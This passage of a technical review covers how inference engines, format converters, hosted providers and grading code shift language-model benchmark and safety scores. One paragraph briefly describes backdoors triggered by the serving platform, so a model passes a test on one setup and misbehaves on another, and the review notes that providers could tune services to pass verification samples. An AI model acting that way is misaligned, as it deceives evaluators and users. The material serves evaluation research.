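For the safety test, Pape and colleagues ran the same two models on JailbreakBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. They again used twelve seeds, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Llama complied with 2% of the requests on every engine. The DeepSeek model's compliance rate ranged from 42.9% on Ollama to 51.8% on vLLM.

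The spread of 8.9 points is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was at most 1.3 points. But JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, so the spread represents about nine requests, and it comes from one of two models. Without Ollama, the spread falls to 4.7 points. It would be risky to conclude that vLLM generally weakens safety training.

The model looked safest on the same engine that made it worst at mathematics. A fault may have made it look safer, as when gibberish passes HarmBench, but Pape and colleagues looked for causes only on GSM8K and GPQA. If a safety score improves after a change of engine, evaluators should check that the model's ordinary abilities have not collapsed.

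The reverse risk is that a developer tests a model on Transformers while users run it on vLLM. In this experiment, DeepSeek's model complied with about three more requests in every hundred on vLLM than on the reference. Somebody could also exploit such differences by tampering with a model so that it passes a test on one setup and misbehaves on another. Pape and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, *Floatdoor* and *VLMSysTrojan*, about backdoors that the platform or system triggers.

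### Hidden defaults

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues switched off one feature of an engine at a time and measured the score again. This table gives the main results, in percentage points.

| Change | DeepSeek, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GPQA | Llama, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama: remove added start marker | +7.4 | +8.3 | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Ollama: disable repetition penalty | +11.7 | +1.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
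| Ollama: disable prefix caching | −0.5 | −1.1 | +3.5 | +1.0 |
| LMDeploy: remove added start marker | +4.7 | not applicable | 0.0 | not applicable |
| LMDeploy: change tie-breaking | +0.1 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 0.0 |
| llama.cpp: disable prefix caching | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| vLLM: disable CUDA graphs | +0.2 | +0.2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Two of Ollama's defaults had the largest effects on GSM8K. The first was adding a beginning-of-text marker to prompts, even in the mode meant to pass them through unchanged. Both models' templates already include this marker, so the models probably received it twice. LMDeploy also added the marker to prompts for DeepSeek's model. The problem did not affect Qwen3 4B, whose template has no such marker.

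The other default was a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the engine less likely to choose tokens that have already appeared. The engine usually divides a repeated token's score by the penalty if the score is positive. A score of 20 drops to 18.2, so the repeated token now ranks below a new token with a score of 19. This can reduce repetition in prose, but a mathematical solution has to repeat the numbers in the problem. Disabling the penalty raised DeepSeek's score on GSM8K from 61.87% to 73.54%.

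For DeepSeek's model, the gains from removing the marker and the penalty separately add up to 19.0 points, more than the gap of 16.6, so the two effects probably overlap. For Llama, the gains add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly its gap of 9.9.

The headline difference of 16.6 points therefore comes largely from settings that differed between engines. The experiment fixed the template and the decoding method, but some engines changed the prompt or the scores afterwards. The figure is a poor estimate of the effect of computer arithmetic. It is still a realistic estimate of what can happen to a careful user, since three security researchers who tried to hold everything constant did not prevent it in their main comparison.

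### How a rounding difference changes a whole answer

Some differences remained after Pape and colleagues accounted for the defaults, and these come from rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. The 16-bit format in the experiment can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 should give 2,049, but the result rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 changes nothing. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 2,048 + 2 = 2,050. In symbols,

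(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.

A language model performs billions of additions for every token it writes. Each engine divides this work among a GPU's processors to suit its own kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, so different engines add the same numbers in different orders. Engines often keep more digits for intermediate sums, which makes the rounding errors much smaller, but the order can still change the result.

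At the end of the calculation, every token in the vocabulary has a score, called a logit. Suppose one engine gives "so" a score of 18.500 and "then" a score of 18.484, which are neighboring values in the 16-bit format. If another engine rounds "so" down by one step and "then" up by one step, the order reverses, and greedy decoding picks "then".

Each engine adds its chosen token to the text and uses the whole text to calculate the next one. Once the two engines choose different tokens, their inputs differ, and even identical arithmetic from then on would not make their outputs match again. For example, the calculation in one answer might add two prices before multiplying by a quantity, while the calculation in the other multiplies first. The results are usually the same, but occasionally one answer contains a mistake that the other does not.

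Pape and colleagues compared the calculations after every layer of the model and found no single layer responsible. Small differences built up from layer to layer until some of them changed the top token.

Longer answers are more likely to diverge because rounding has more chances to change a token. If rounding has a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing each token, independently of the others, an answer of 200 tokens has a 9.5% chance of diverging somewhere, and one of 10,000 tokens has a 99.3% chance. Length helps explain why reasoning models diverged more in the experiment, although their calculations also drifted further from the reference before any token changed.

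Software also differs in how it breaks exact ties between token scores. PyTorch chooses the tied token with the lowest number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy used several processors at once to find the highest score, so its choice in a tie depended on timing. When Pape and colleagues made LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule, DeepSeek's score on GPQA fell by 3.5 points, or seven questions. There is no reason to think the lower-numbered token is generally a worse choice, but on a benchmark with so few questions, a handful of arbitrary changes can produce a difference that looks meaningful.

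Prefix caching and CUDA graphs had similarly erratic effects. Prefix caching saves the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them for later prompts that begin the same way. It divides the prompt differently, which changes the order of additions. CUDA graphs record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it as one unit. Disabling either feature sometimes raised a score and sometimes lowered it. Even when the average stayed exactly the same, some individual answers changed.

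### Different attention code in one engine

Two people who both report using vLLM may still run different arithmetic, because vLLM lets users choose between FlashAttention and FlashInfer, which compute the same attention operation in different ways. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of experiments on running language models, Verma (2026) kept vLLM fixed and changed only the attention code.

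Switching the attention code changed the text of 55.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to 256 GSM8K questions under greedy decoding. Repeated runs with the same attention code differed in only 0.86% of cases, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the result. In the median changed answer, the first difference appeared around character 224. With a shorter limit on answer length, the switch changed 39.1% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 43.0% from Mistral 7B.

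Accuracy changed much less than the wording. Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a difference of six questions. Verma does not treat this as evidence that FlashInfer is better, since the difference comes from a single set of questions.

A more thorough test of prefix caching in the same book used five sets of 200 questions. Turning caching on changed 46.9% of Qwen3-8B's answers but lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on average, well within the variation between sets. About 1.5% of all answers went from right to wrong, and about 1.4% went from wrong to right.

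A stable average is reassuring on a mathematics test but might be less so in a safety evaluation. If 1.5% of refusals turn into harmful answers while 1.4% of harmful answers turn into refusals, the average barely changes, but different prompts now produce harmful answers. A developer who fixes the failures found in one setup may miss those that appear only with other attention code or cache settings. Verma's tests did not include safety prompts, so the rates may not carry over to them.

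### How much the choice of engine matters

Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark that Pape and colleagues tested, the median spread between the highest and lowest score was 3.3 points, and eight spreads were below 2. Ollama caused the three largest spreads. Without it, the spread for DeepSeek's model on GSM8K falls from 16.6 to 4.9 points, and the largest spread for any combination is 5.3 points, for Qwen3 30B on GPQA.

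Even some of these differences may be due to chance, because there are so few questions. On GPQA, one question is worth half a point. If a change of engine makes 40 answers switch between right and wrong, and each is equally likely to switch in either direction, the net change will typically be about √40, or six questions, which is 3 points. The spread across six engines would usually be larger, even if none of them were better than the others.

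The ranking of the five models hardly changed either. It matched the ranking on Transformers, the reference engine, in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and alternative engine. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where DeepSeek's model overtook Qwen3 4B by one question. When Pape and colleagues changed LMDeploy's rule for ties, the usual order returned.

This is partly because the five models differ greatly in ability. Models at the top of a leaderboard may be less than a point apart, and a change of engine could easily reorder them. The order can also change when people compare results from different engines. Llama beat DeepSeek's model on GSM8K by at least 5 points on every engine, but someone who took Llama's score from Ollama (74.30%) and DeepSeek's from Transformers (78.47%) would conclude that DeepSeek's model was better.

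Ollama's results do not show that every unusual engine is unreliable, but excluding them would not give a fairer picture of what users experience, because many people run models with these defaults. For a researcher comparing two models, a few points of uncertainty is probably the better estimate once the prompt and decoding settings have been checked. The large gaps also matter to a developer who wants to know how a model will behave on users' computers.

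All the models that Pape and colleagues tested were text-only transformers with no more than 30 billion parameters. Larger models might diverge less if they assign higher probabilities to the words they generate, but they might diverge more if they write longer answers. We can't tell from these results which effect is stronger.

### What researchers report about their engines

When a study doesn't report its inference engine, a possible difference from other studies goes unrecorded, and there are many engines to choose from. Pape and colleagues counted 200 as of January 2026. They included only software that could load a transformer and generate text, supported open-weight or local models, and had either 100 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity) or an active online service. About 61% were programs that people run on their own hardware, 26% were hosted services, and 14% passed requests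 on to other companies' services.

Maintenance is a problem for self-hosted engines, which people run themselves. Of the 44 engines whose main version had received no updates for six months, 43 were self-hosted, which is roughly one in three of all self-hosted engines. A researcher trying to repeat an old result may therefore need software that nobody has adapted to current chips and drivers.

To see what scientists report, Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to select the 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight models to generate text. Of these, 6,761 linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 without a link, only 820 (36%) named the inference engine.

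Of the papers with links, 6,098 pointed directly to GitHub. Among those repositories, 460 had no code because it had been deleted or never uploaded, 3,860 included a file listing the required software, and 1,778 had code but no such file. About 43% of the 9,018 papers came with a machine-readable list of software, and about 19% neither had usable code nor named an engine in the text.

These figures suggest somewhat more reporting than the paper's claim that researchers "rarely" report the inference stack. They may still overstate reporting, since a list of required software often leaves out exact version numbers and defaults such as Ollama's repetition penalty. The language model's screening was also imperfect. When Pape and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand at each stage, they agreed with the model on 88% of decisions about which papers to include, 96% about code and 94% about engines.

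Pape and colleagues recommend that people who run their own models report the engine and its version, the exact model file and precision, the hardware, the decoding settings, how the engine handled the template, and which optimizations were on. They also want researchers to publish the score for each question, so that others can compare two systems question by question. They suggest that leaderboards run models on both a reference implementation and a fast engine when resources allow, and report the difference.

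Evaluations would take much longer if everyone had to use the slow reference. In one of Verma's tests, vLLM generated 13,392 tokens per second on a single H100, while Transformers generated 654 when processing 32 prompts at a time and 24 when processing one. A safety evaluation that took a day on vLLM would take almost three weeks at the higher Transformers speed.

### Deterministic inference

Engine developers are working on a fix for the effect of batching on a model's answers. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and its kernels may divide up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The answer to one person's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Verma showed that this can happen even with greedy decoding. In one run, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer alone and in batches of 32 and 128 copies of the prompt, but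 its answer in a batch of eight differed from the 58th token onwards. Later repetitions did not reproduce this pattern, so the example shows that batch size can matter but not how often it does.

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, introduced kernels that avoid this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Vosti* (2026), which presents a new inference system, reports that such batch-invariant kernels became optional modes in vLLM and SGLang less than a year after the blog post that introduced them. DeepSeek also built them into the training software for its V4 model.

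Fixing the batch order is not enough for full repeatability. *Vosti* defines an inference system as deterministic if the same model, deployment settings, prompt and sampler state always produce bit-for-bit identical logits at every position. Its tests varied the batch size, the way the engine divided a long prompt into pieces, and whether the engine reused the beginning of an earlier prompt. They also compared the logits the engine computed when reading a text with those it computed when generating the same text. Both vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode produced mismatched logits.

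Repeatability also slows inference. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch needed deterministic results, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. Developers must also write and maintain a second set of kernels for each kind of hardware, which adds to fragmentation even though it reduces one of its effects. *LLM-42* proposes generating text with the fast kernels and verifying it afterwards.

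*CoRun* (2026) keeps the batch size fixed by padding incomplete batches with dummy entries. Most kernels then need only what the paper calls position invariance, meaning that a request gets the same result wherever it sits in the batch and whatever the other requests contain. This is easier to achieve than batch invariance, which requires the same result in any batch of any size, and it lets the engine keep using fast kernels designed for the fixed size. A few operations don't meet even the weaker condition and need separate treatment. *Vosti* takes a different approach and reports speeds comparable to production engines when most of the work is writing answers rather than reading prompts.

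Whether deterministic inference is worth its drawbacks depends on the purpose. Verma distinguishes between reproducing average scores, reproducing the outcome of a task within a set tolerance, and reproducing exactly the same tokens. Comparing two models usually requires only stable averages, which repeated runs can provide. Someone investigating why a model produced a particular harmful answer may need the exact tokens, and deterministic inference would then help a great deal.

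Making each engine's output repeatable would not make different engines agree. In the experiment by Pape and colleagues, most engines already gave identical GSM8K scores for all twelve seeds, because they processed one prompt at a time with greedy decoding. Ollama scored 61.87% on every run, while Transformers scored 78.47%. An evaluator who saw only one of those engines would find no variation and could easily mistake repeatability for accuracy. Until engines agree, the safest course is to test a model on the engine and settings that its users will have.

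## Failure reports and measurements from converters and hosted models

Many people use a model in software that the model's developers never tested. An engineer may have converted the model to another file format so that it runs on a phone or in a program that doesn't use Python, or a company may run it on its own servers and let users reach it only over the internet. Bug reports and conversion tests show what can go wrong in a conversion. It is harder to find out what happens on a company's servers, because outsiders can only send requests and study the replies.

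### ONNX and its converters

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is the main shared format for models. Facebook's PyTorch team developed it under the name Toffee, and Facebook and Microsoft announced it under its current name in September 2017. IBM, Intel, AMD, Arm, Qualcomm and Huawei later announced their support, and the project now belongs to the Linux Foundation. In December 2017, Khronos released a provisional version of its own format, NNEF. Khronos also offers tools that translate between the two formats.

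An ONNX file describes a model as a graph. Each node applies an operator, such as addition or matrix multiplication, to arrays of numbers and passes the result to later nodes. The format defines what each operator does and which types of number the arrays can hold. These definitions change as frameworks add features. Jajal, Jiang and colleagues count 18 versions of the operator list by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates (*Interoperability in Deep Learning*, 2024).

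They divide a typical converter into five stages:

1. *Load.* The converter reads the framework's model and builds a first graph. For PyTorch models this involves tracing, which means running the model on an example input and recording the operations.
2. *Convert nodes.* It replaces each of the framework's operations with one or more ONNX operators.
3. *Optimize.* It merges steps that one operator can do together and removes calculations whose results nothing uses.
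4. *Export.* It writes the graph to a file.
5. *Validate.* It checks that the file follows the ONNX specification and that the new model behaves like the old one.

In a simple example of node conversion, the converter replaces PyTorch's torch.max function with two ONNX operators. The function finds the largest number in each row of a table and that number's position. For the rows (3, 7, 5) and (9, 2, 4), it returns the values 7 and 9 and the positions 1 and 0, since PyTorch counts from zero. In the ONNX version, ReduceMax finds the values and ArgMax finds the positions.

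Even here, the converter's author has to handle a difference in output shape. By default, PyTorch returns the values as a plain list, (7, 9), while ReduceMax returns a table with two rows and one column. Suppose the next step adds the list (10, 20). PyTorch gives (17, 29). If the author forgot to change ReduceMax's default, ONNX would add each number in the list to each number in the column, giving a two-by-two table with rows (17, 27) and (19, 29). A later operation might reject this table with an error, or it might accept it.

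### A survey of 92 users

Jajal and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face users to find out how often engineers have such problems. They invited 2,213 users and received 92 valid responses (4%). Of the respondents, 42% used ONNX, 16% used other exchange tools such as NNEF, and 41% used none. Engineers mostly wanted these tools to deploy models or move them between frameworks. One respondent used ONNX to bring PyTorch models into a framework for the programming language Elixir.

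Of the 54 people who answered a question about whether they commonly had problems with ONNX models, 32 (59%) said they did. Nineteen of the 32 mentioned crashes, and 19 mentioned differences in performance between the original and converted models.

The 59% is hard to interpret because 54 people answered the question but only 39 had said they used ONNX. The low response rate is a bigger problem. Jajal and colleagues chose their sample size to get a margin of error of 10 points, but that margin holds only if the people who replied resemble those who didn't. Without this assumption, the survey shows only that between 2% and 98% of the people invited used ONNX, since 39 said they did and 2,121 never replied. People who had struggled with a converter may have been more likely to answer. The survey is useful as a list of problems that engineers meet, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

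### Two hundred bug reports

Jajal and colleagues also studied GitHub bug reports for the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters, the two with the most reports. They kept only closed reports with enough information to analyze, such as a link to the fix. This left 327 reports for PyTorch and 242 for TensorFlow, and they randomly sampled 100 from each.

Node conversion accounted for 148 of the 200 failures (74%). Another 19 occurred during optimization, 11 during loading, three during validation and one during export. The other 18 reports did not contain enough detail to identify the stage.

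In 112 cases (56%) the software crashed, which is a visible failure. In 65 cases (33%) the converter produced a model that ran but computed something else, which is a silent difference. The causes were not the same:

| Main cause | Crashes | Models that computed something else |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible software | 47 | 7 |
| Wrong type of operator or data | 22 | 30 |
| Faulty algorithm in the converter | 7 | 13 |
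| Wrong array shape | 9 | 11 |
| Misuse of a programming interface | 11 | 1 |
| Other | 16 | 3 |
| Total | 112 | 65 |

Errors in types, shapes and algorithms are more likely to go unnoticed than incompatible versions of two libraries, which usually stop the program. The TensorFlow converter had 18 faulty algorithms and the PyTorch converter had 6. Jajal and colleagues suspect that this is because PyTorch's own engineers maintain its converter, while the ONNX team maintains the TensorFlow converter and may know less about that framework. They did not test this explanation.

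These figures are shares of reported bugs, so they don't measure how likely a conversion is to fail. They probably also understate silent differences, because every crash produces an error message, but a user discovers a silent difference only by comparing the two models' outputs. If users had reported every crash but only one in three silent differences, the true numbers behind this sample would be 112 crashes and 195 silent differences. The sample also leaves out unfixed bugs.

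### Testing possible causes

Jajal and colleagues concluded that updates to ONNX itself were not an important cause of failures. They checked whether more bugs appeared after larger updates to the operator list and found only a weak correlation of 0.34. The evidence is thin because there were few updates to compare and bug reports often omit the ONNX version, so they had to assign each bug to the latest release before it.

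They also tested whether some models are harder to convert than others. They took 1,761 real models from Hugging Face that existed in both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and generated another 3,544 at random with a program called NNSmith. They converted each model, loaded the result into Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, and compared its outputs with the original's.

| Outcome | Real, TensorFlow | Real, PyTorch | Generated, TensorFlow | Generated, PyTorch |
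|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own preparation step failed | 456 | 342 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Converter failed | 65 | 20 | 800 | 2 |
| Converted model would not load | 19 | 27 | 757 | 741 |
| Ran with different outputs | 9 | 11 | 220 | 100 |
| Ran with matching outputs | 1,212 | 1,361 | 43 | 881 |

Fewer than 1% of the real models that ran after conversion gave different outputs. Among the generated models that ran, the share was 10% for those from PyTorch and 84% for those from TensorFlow. Conversion is therefore much riskier for unusual models than for ordinary ones, which mostly convert well.

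But the test was very strict, counting two outputs as different if any number differed by 0.0000001 or more. 32-bit floating-point numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.00000012 apart, so a rounding difference in the last digit was enough to fail. NNSmith's own checks allow differences 10,000 times larger. Some of the 320 mismatches may therefore be harmless.

The mismatches seemed to depend more on the order of operators than on any single operator, since the models that failed and those that passed used almost the same operators. Of the 320 mismatched models, 312 contained a sequence of operators that never appeared in a correct model. This evidence is more convincing for PyTorch, which had 881 correct models, than for TensorFlow, which had only 43, so many harmless sequences would be missing from them by chance. Jajal and colleagues did not test the suspicious sequences separately, so they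 can't say whether these cause the errors.

The converters' own test suites would catch few of these problems because they shared only 37 operator sequences with the mismatched models. Even models with a familiar architecture can fail to convert. Among TensorFlow versions of T5, a language model from Google, 183 converted correctly and 56 failed in the converter, and Jajal and colleagues could not find out why.

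### Conversions that change a model's answers

Image classifiers make silent differences easy to see, because each picture gets one label. *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023) describes an experiment with three well-known classifiers, MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3. The researchers used ONNX to convert each model from each of four frameworks (PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and TensorFlow Lite, which is meant for phones) to each of the other three, for a total of 36 conversions.

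Ten of the 36 conversions crashed, and another ten finished but produced a model that labeled more than 35% of the pictures differently from the original. More than half of the conversions therefore went badly wrong. The researchers used common open-source converters with their default settings, so an expert might have done better. Jajal and colleagues cite this work as finding failures in 10 of the 36 conversions, which counts only the crashes.

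Small errors are harder to catch. When the researchers converted InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, the converted model labelled about 4% of the pictures differently. It labelled a picture of a wallaby as an Italian greyhound and one of a black grouse as a bee. The converter should have copied the model's parameters exactly, but they differed from the originals by 0.0003 on average. Restoring the original parameters removed all the differences.

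*FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that looks for six types of conversion fault and tries to repair them. It fixed 462 of the 755 faults it detected. In one case, the converter accepted a wrong input size without a warning, and the error changed 37% of the labels. The program finds faults by comparing the converted model with the original, so it can't help a user who has only the converted file.

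None of these studies converted a guard model, but a guard model is also a classifier. If conversion changed 4% of its verdicts, as happened with InceptionV3's labels, about 13 of the 320 answers in HarmBench would get different verdicts. An evaluator using the original model and a company using the converted one would then disagree about whether those answers were safe.

### What newer exporters have changed

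Most of this evidence is about an older version of PyTorch's exporter, the converter that writes ONNX files. PyTorch made a newer exporter the default in version 2.9. From version 2.10, users get an error when the new exporter fails, because PyTorch no longer switches back to the old one automatically.

PyTorch's official documentation, *torch.onnx* (2025), explains that the new exporter also records the conditions that input shapes must meet for its graph to be valid. This addresses a weakness of tracing. If a model handles texts of up to 1,000 tokens one way and longer texts another, a simple trace made with a short example contains only the method for short texts, and the exported model would apply that method to long texts too.

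Users can still make mistakes. The exporter fixes the size of the inputs to match the example unless the user asks for flexible sizes. It also fixes the value of any input that isn't an array. For instance, if someone passes in a safety threshold as an ordinary Python number, changing it later requires exporting the model again. PyTorch can check the exported model with ONNX Runtime, but this option is off by default.

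Developers filed the 200 bug reports before the new exporter existed, so we can't use them to judge whether it makes fewer silent errors. For a safety-critical model, it's sensible to turn on the check and also compare the two versions on a few hundred realistic inputs.

### The same model from different companies

Users of a hosted model don't have a file to check. They send a request to a company, called a provider, and receive an answer. A popular open-weight model may have twenty or more providers.

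Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied these services from October to December 2025. Their data came from AI Ping, a platform that measures providers and forwards customers' requests to them. They describe a hosted model as

*S* = (*v*, *p*, *π*, *W*, *C*, *L*, *R*, *t*),

where *v* is the version of the model, *p* the provider, *π* the request format and features it supports, *W* the length of text it accepts, *C* the price, *L* the speed, *R* the reliability and *t* the time of measurement. Two services can share a model name and differ in everything else.

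AI Ping listed 29 providers, of which 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Prices for popular models were mostly within 5% of the official price, but speed varied much more. Slow responses made up less than 0.3% of the total at some providers and almost 5% at others. Li and colleagues do not publish the threshold for a slow response. They also tested request formats at 18 providers and found that, for a given model, an average of 12.2 supported OpenAI's format and 3.6 supported Anthropic's.

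Some of the errors Li and colleagues found could distort a safety test. When a request failed, some providers returned the standard success code with an empty reply. A harness that didn't check for this would record a blank answer, which passes HarmBench just as gibberish does. If a provider returned blanks for 10% of the 320 requests, the harness would count 32 failed requests as safe behavior. Li and colleagues put this error in their highest-frequency category but give no percentage.

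For several models, the delay before the first word was also shorter at the end of the study than in the first week after launch. Li and colleagues attribute this to providers improving their setups. Such improvements could also affect the answers, as changes to engine settings do, but the study did not examine this.

The study did not compare the quality of the providers' answers, which limits what we can conclude from its results on routing, the practice of choosing a provider for each request. Over about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, routing would have lowered the price from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan, a saving of 37.8%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routing raised the average speed by about 90%. But a provider may be cheaper or faster because it runs a compressed version of the model, so the saving or extra speed may come with worse answers. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI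 Ping, which benefits if customers value routing. They declare this conflict of interest and warn that their results don't show that the providers' answers are equally good.

Routing makes safety testing harder too. In AI Ping's data, 77.1% of default routing settings prioritized performance. A user who sends ten requests for one model may get answers from several providers, and an evaluator may have tested none of them.

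### Testing whether a service runs the original model

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) addresses the question of which model a provider is really running. According to Li and colleagues, it treats this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The evaluator collects answers from the original model and the service, then calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the service were running the original model.

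Suppose the original model refuses a borderline request in 90 of 100 attempts, and the service refuses it in 78. If both had the same refusal rate, a gap of 12 or more in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time, so the evaluator has good reason to suspect a difference. But someone who tested 23 providers identical to the original with a 5% threshold would wrongly flag about one of them, so testing many providers requires a stricter threshold.

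A test that finds a difference between two systems doesn't identify the cause. The provider may have compressed the model, added a system prompt or changed the temperature, and the change could make the service more or less dangerous. If the test finds no difference, that result covers only the prompts used. An evaluator who asks both systems only about history and cooking won't detect a change in how they respond to requests for malware.

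Small differences in dangerous behavior also take many answers to detect. Let *p*₁ be the share of harmful requests that the original model complies with, and *p*₂ the share for the service. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the evaluator needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent answers from each. If the original complies with 2% of requests and the service with 4%, *n* is about 1,140. JailbreakBench, with its 100 harmful requests, is far too small to detect such a doubling in a single run.

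### Moonshot's checks for Kimi K2

The developer of an open-weight model has a reason to check other providers, since users may blame the model for a provider's mistakes. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, began checking providers of its model Kimi K2. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that the company had seen large differences in how well providers handled tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software, for example to run a search or open a file. Customers were choosing providers by price and speed and overlooking these differences.

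The check sends the same prompts to a provider and to Moonshot's own service. *k2 verifier*, the documentation for a version in another testing tool, EvalScope, describes measuring whether the provider's model calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's, and whether the provider's calls follow the schema, the list of fields that the tool expects.

The first measurement is an F1 score, which combines missed calls and unnecessary ones:

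F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

Here *TP* is the number of prompts on which both services call a tool, *FP* the number on which only the provider does, and *FN* the number on which only Moonshot does. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 1,286 prompts, and the provider does so on 1,200 of these and on 100 others. The score is 2,400 / (2,400 + 100 + 86), or about 0.93. Moonshot ran its November 2025 tests at a temperature of 1.0, so even a perfect copy would score slightly below 1.

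vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives Moonshot's own results on 4,000 prompts. Its standard service made 1,286 tool calls and its faster Turbo service 1,301, and every call followed the schema. With no errors in 2,587 calls, the true error rate is probably below about 0.12%. Moonshot's serving software may deserve some of the credit, because a provider can force a model's output to fit a schema.

The article then describes a test of the downloadable version of Kimi K2 on vLLM, with the exact model revision and vLLM version recorded. The first results were "broken", not just worse. Knowing which model a provider runs is therefore not enough to predict how the model will behave.

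Moonshot AI has since extended the checks. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* adds the reasoning version of the model and recommends settings for other benchmarks. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a wider set of tests covering images, programming and competition mathematics. The mathematics test requires long answers, which can expose compression errors that short tests miss. Moonshot also works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix faults at their source, gives providers early access to new models, and plans a public leaderboard.

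The listed tests are useful, but none measures whether a provider's model refuses harmful requests. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K2 itself, so it is judging its competitors by how closely they match its own service. A provider could also tune its system to do well on the official sample that EvalScope uses, which contains half of the tool-call prompts. Tests by an independent organization that kept its prompts secret would be more convincing.

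### Why testing the downloaded model isn't enough

Suppose an evaluator finds that a downloaded open-weight model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and a company then offers the same model to the public. Li and colleagues list changes the company might make without changing the model's name: compressing the model, fine-tuning it, adding a watermark or a safety filter, rewriting prompts, altering the decoding defaults, or sending some requests to a related model. The 2% figure doesn't apply to the service after any of these changes, and even an unmodified model can answer differently on another inference engine.

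The service could be less dangerous than the model alone, because a good filter could block most of the harmful requests that the model would have answered. But evaluators who test only the service would then learn little about how the model behaves when people download it and run it without the filter. Evaluators need to test both, and anyone who publishes a safety score should state which one it applies to.

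Providers could make this much easier by publishing more about their services.

| What a provider could publish | What evaluators could do with it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model revision, its precision and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its files | Download the same files and test them | Whether the provider's servers really use those files |
| The engine version, chat template and default decoding settings | Rebuild most of the setup on their own computers | The effects of the provider's hardware and of other users' requests |
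| Any added system prompt or safety filter, or at least its version | Judge whether a test of the bare model is relevant | How well a secret filter works |
| A version label in each reply and a dated list of changes | See when old test results no longer apply | Whether the provider reports every change |
| Results of safety tests on the live service, for each question | Compare the service with the original model | How it responds to other requests |

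Most of this would be little burden for a provider, since its engineers need the same information to run the service. The main exception is the filter, because publishing its full rules could help people get around it. A provider might reasonably share those rules only with evaluators it trusts.

Tests on the live service matter most, because a correct description of the setup would not have revealed the problem with Kimi K2 on vLLM. These tests also have to continue after launch. A provider could send its service 100 harmful requests a day and compare the answers with those from the original model. If the requests varied enough, the provider would need about eleven days to collect the 1,140 answers required to detect a rise in compliance from 2% to 4%. It could get a faster warning by running the full set after every change to the model, the engine or the filter.

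## Audits of published evaluation results

In 2023 the language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU when evaluated with Stanford's HELM, but 48.8% with EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is among the easiest tests to grade because it consists of multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%.

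### Three ways to grade a multiple-choice answer

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains where the difference came from. The company ranked open models on a public leaderboard that used EleutherAI's harness, and users noticed that LLaMA scored much lower there than in the paper that introduced it. LLaMA's developers had adapted a third program, the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Hugging Face then ran eight models through all three programs.

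All three programs first showed the model five solved examples, and their prompts were almost the same. The original code began with a line naming the subject. HELM kept this line, with an extra space, and put "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's harness also used "Question:", but it left out the subject line and put "Choices:" before the options.

The three implementations differed more in what they accepted as an answer. The original code compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and ignores every other word. HELM lets the model write its answer and counts it as correct only if it is the right letter. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

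Suppose the right answer is A, and the model gives a 30% probability to the irrelevant word "Zygote", 25% to A, 20% to B, 15% to C and 10% to D. The original code marks the model correct because A beats the other letters. HELM marks it wrong because the model writes "Zygote". For EleutherAI's harness, the wording of the options matters too. If the text of option A has a probability of 0.001 once the model has written "A", and the text of option B has 0.004 after "B", the complete answers have probabilities of

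0.25 × 0.001 = 0.00025 and 0.20 × 0.004 = 0.0008,

so B wins and the model is wrong. Long answers tend to have low probabilities, so a harness can also divide the logarithm of each probability by the number of tokens. If answer A has 14 tokens and answer B has 10, the results are −0.59 and −0.71, and A wins again.

| Model | HELM | Original code | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
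| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
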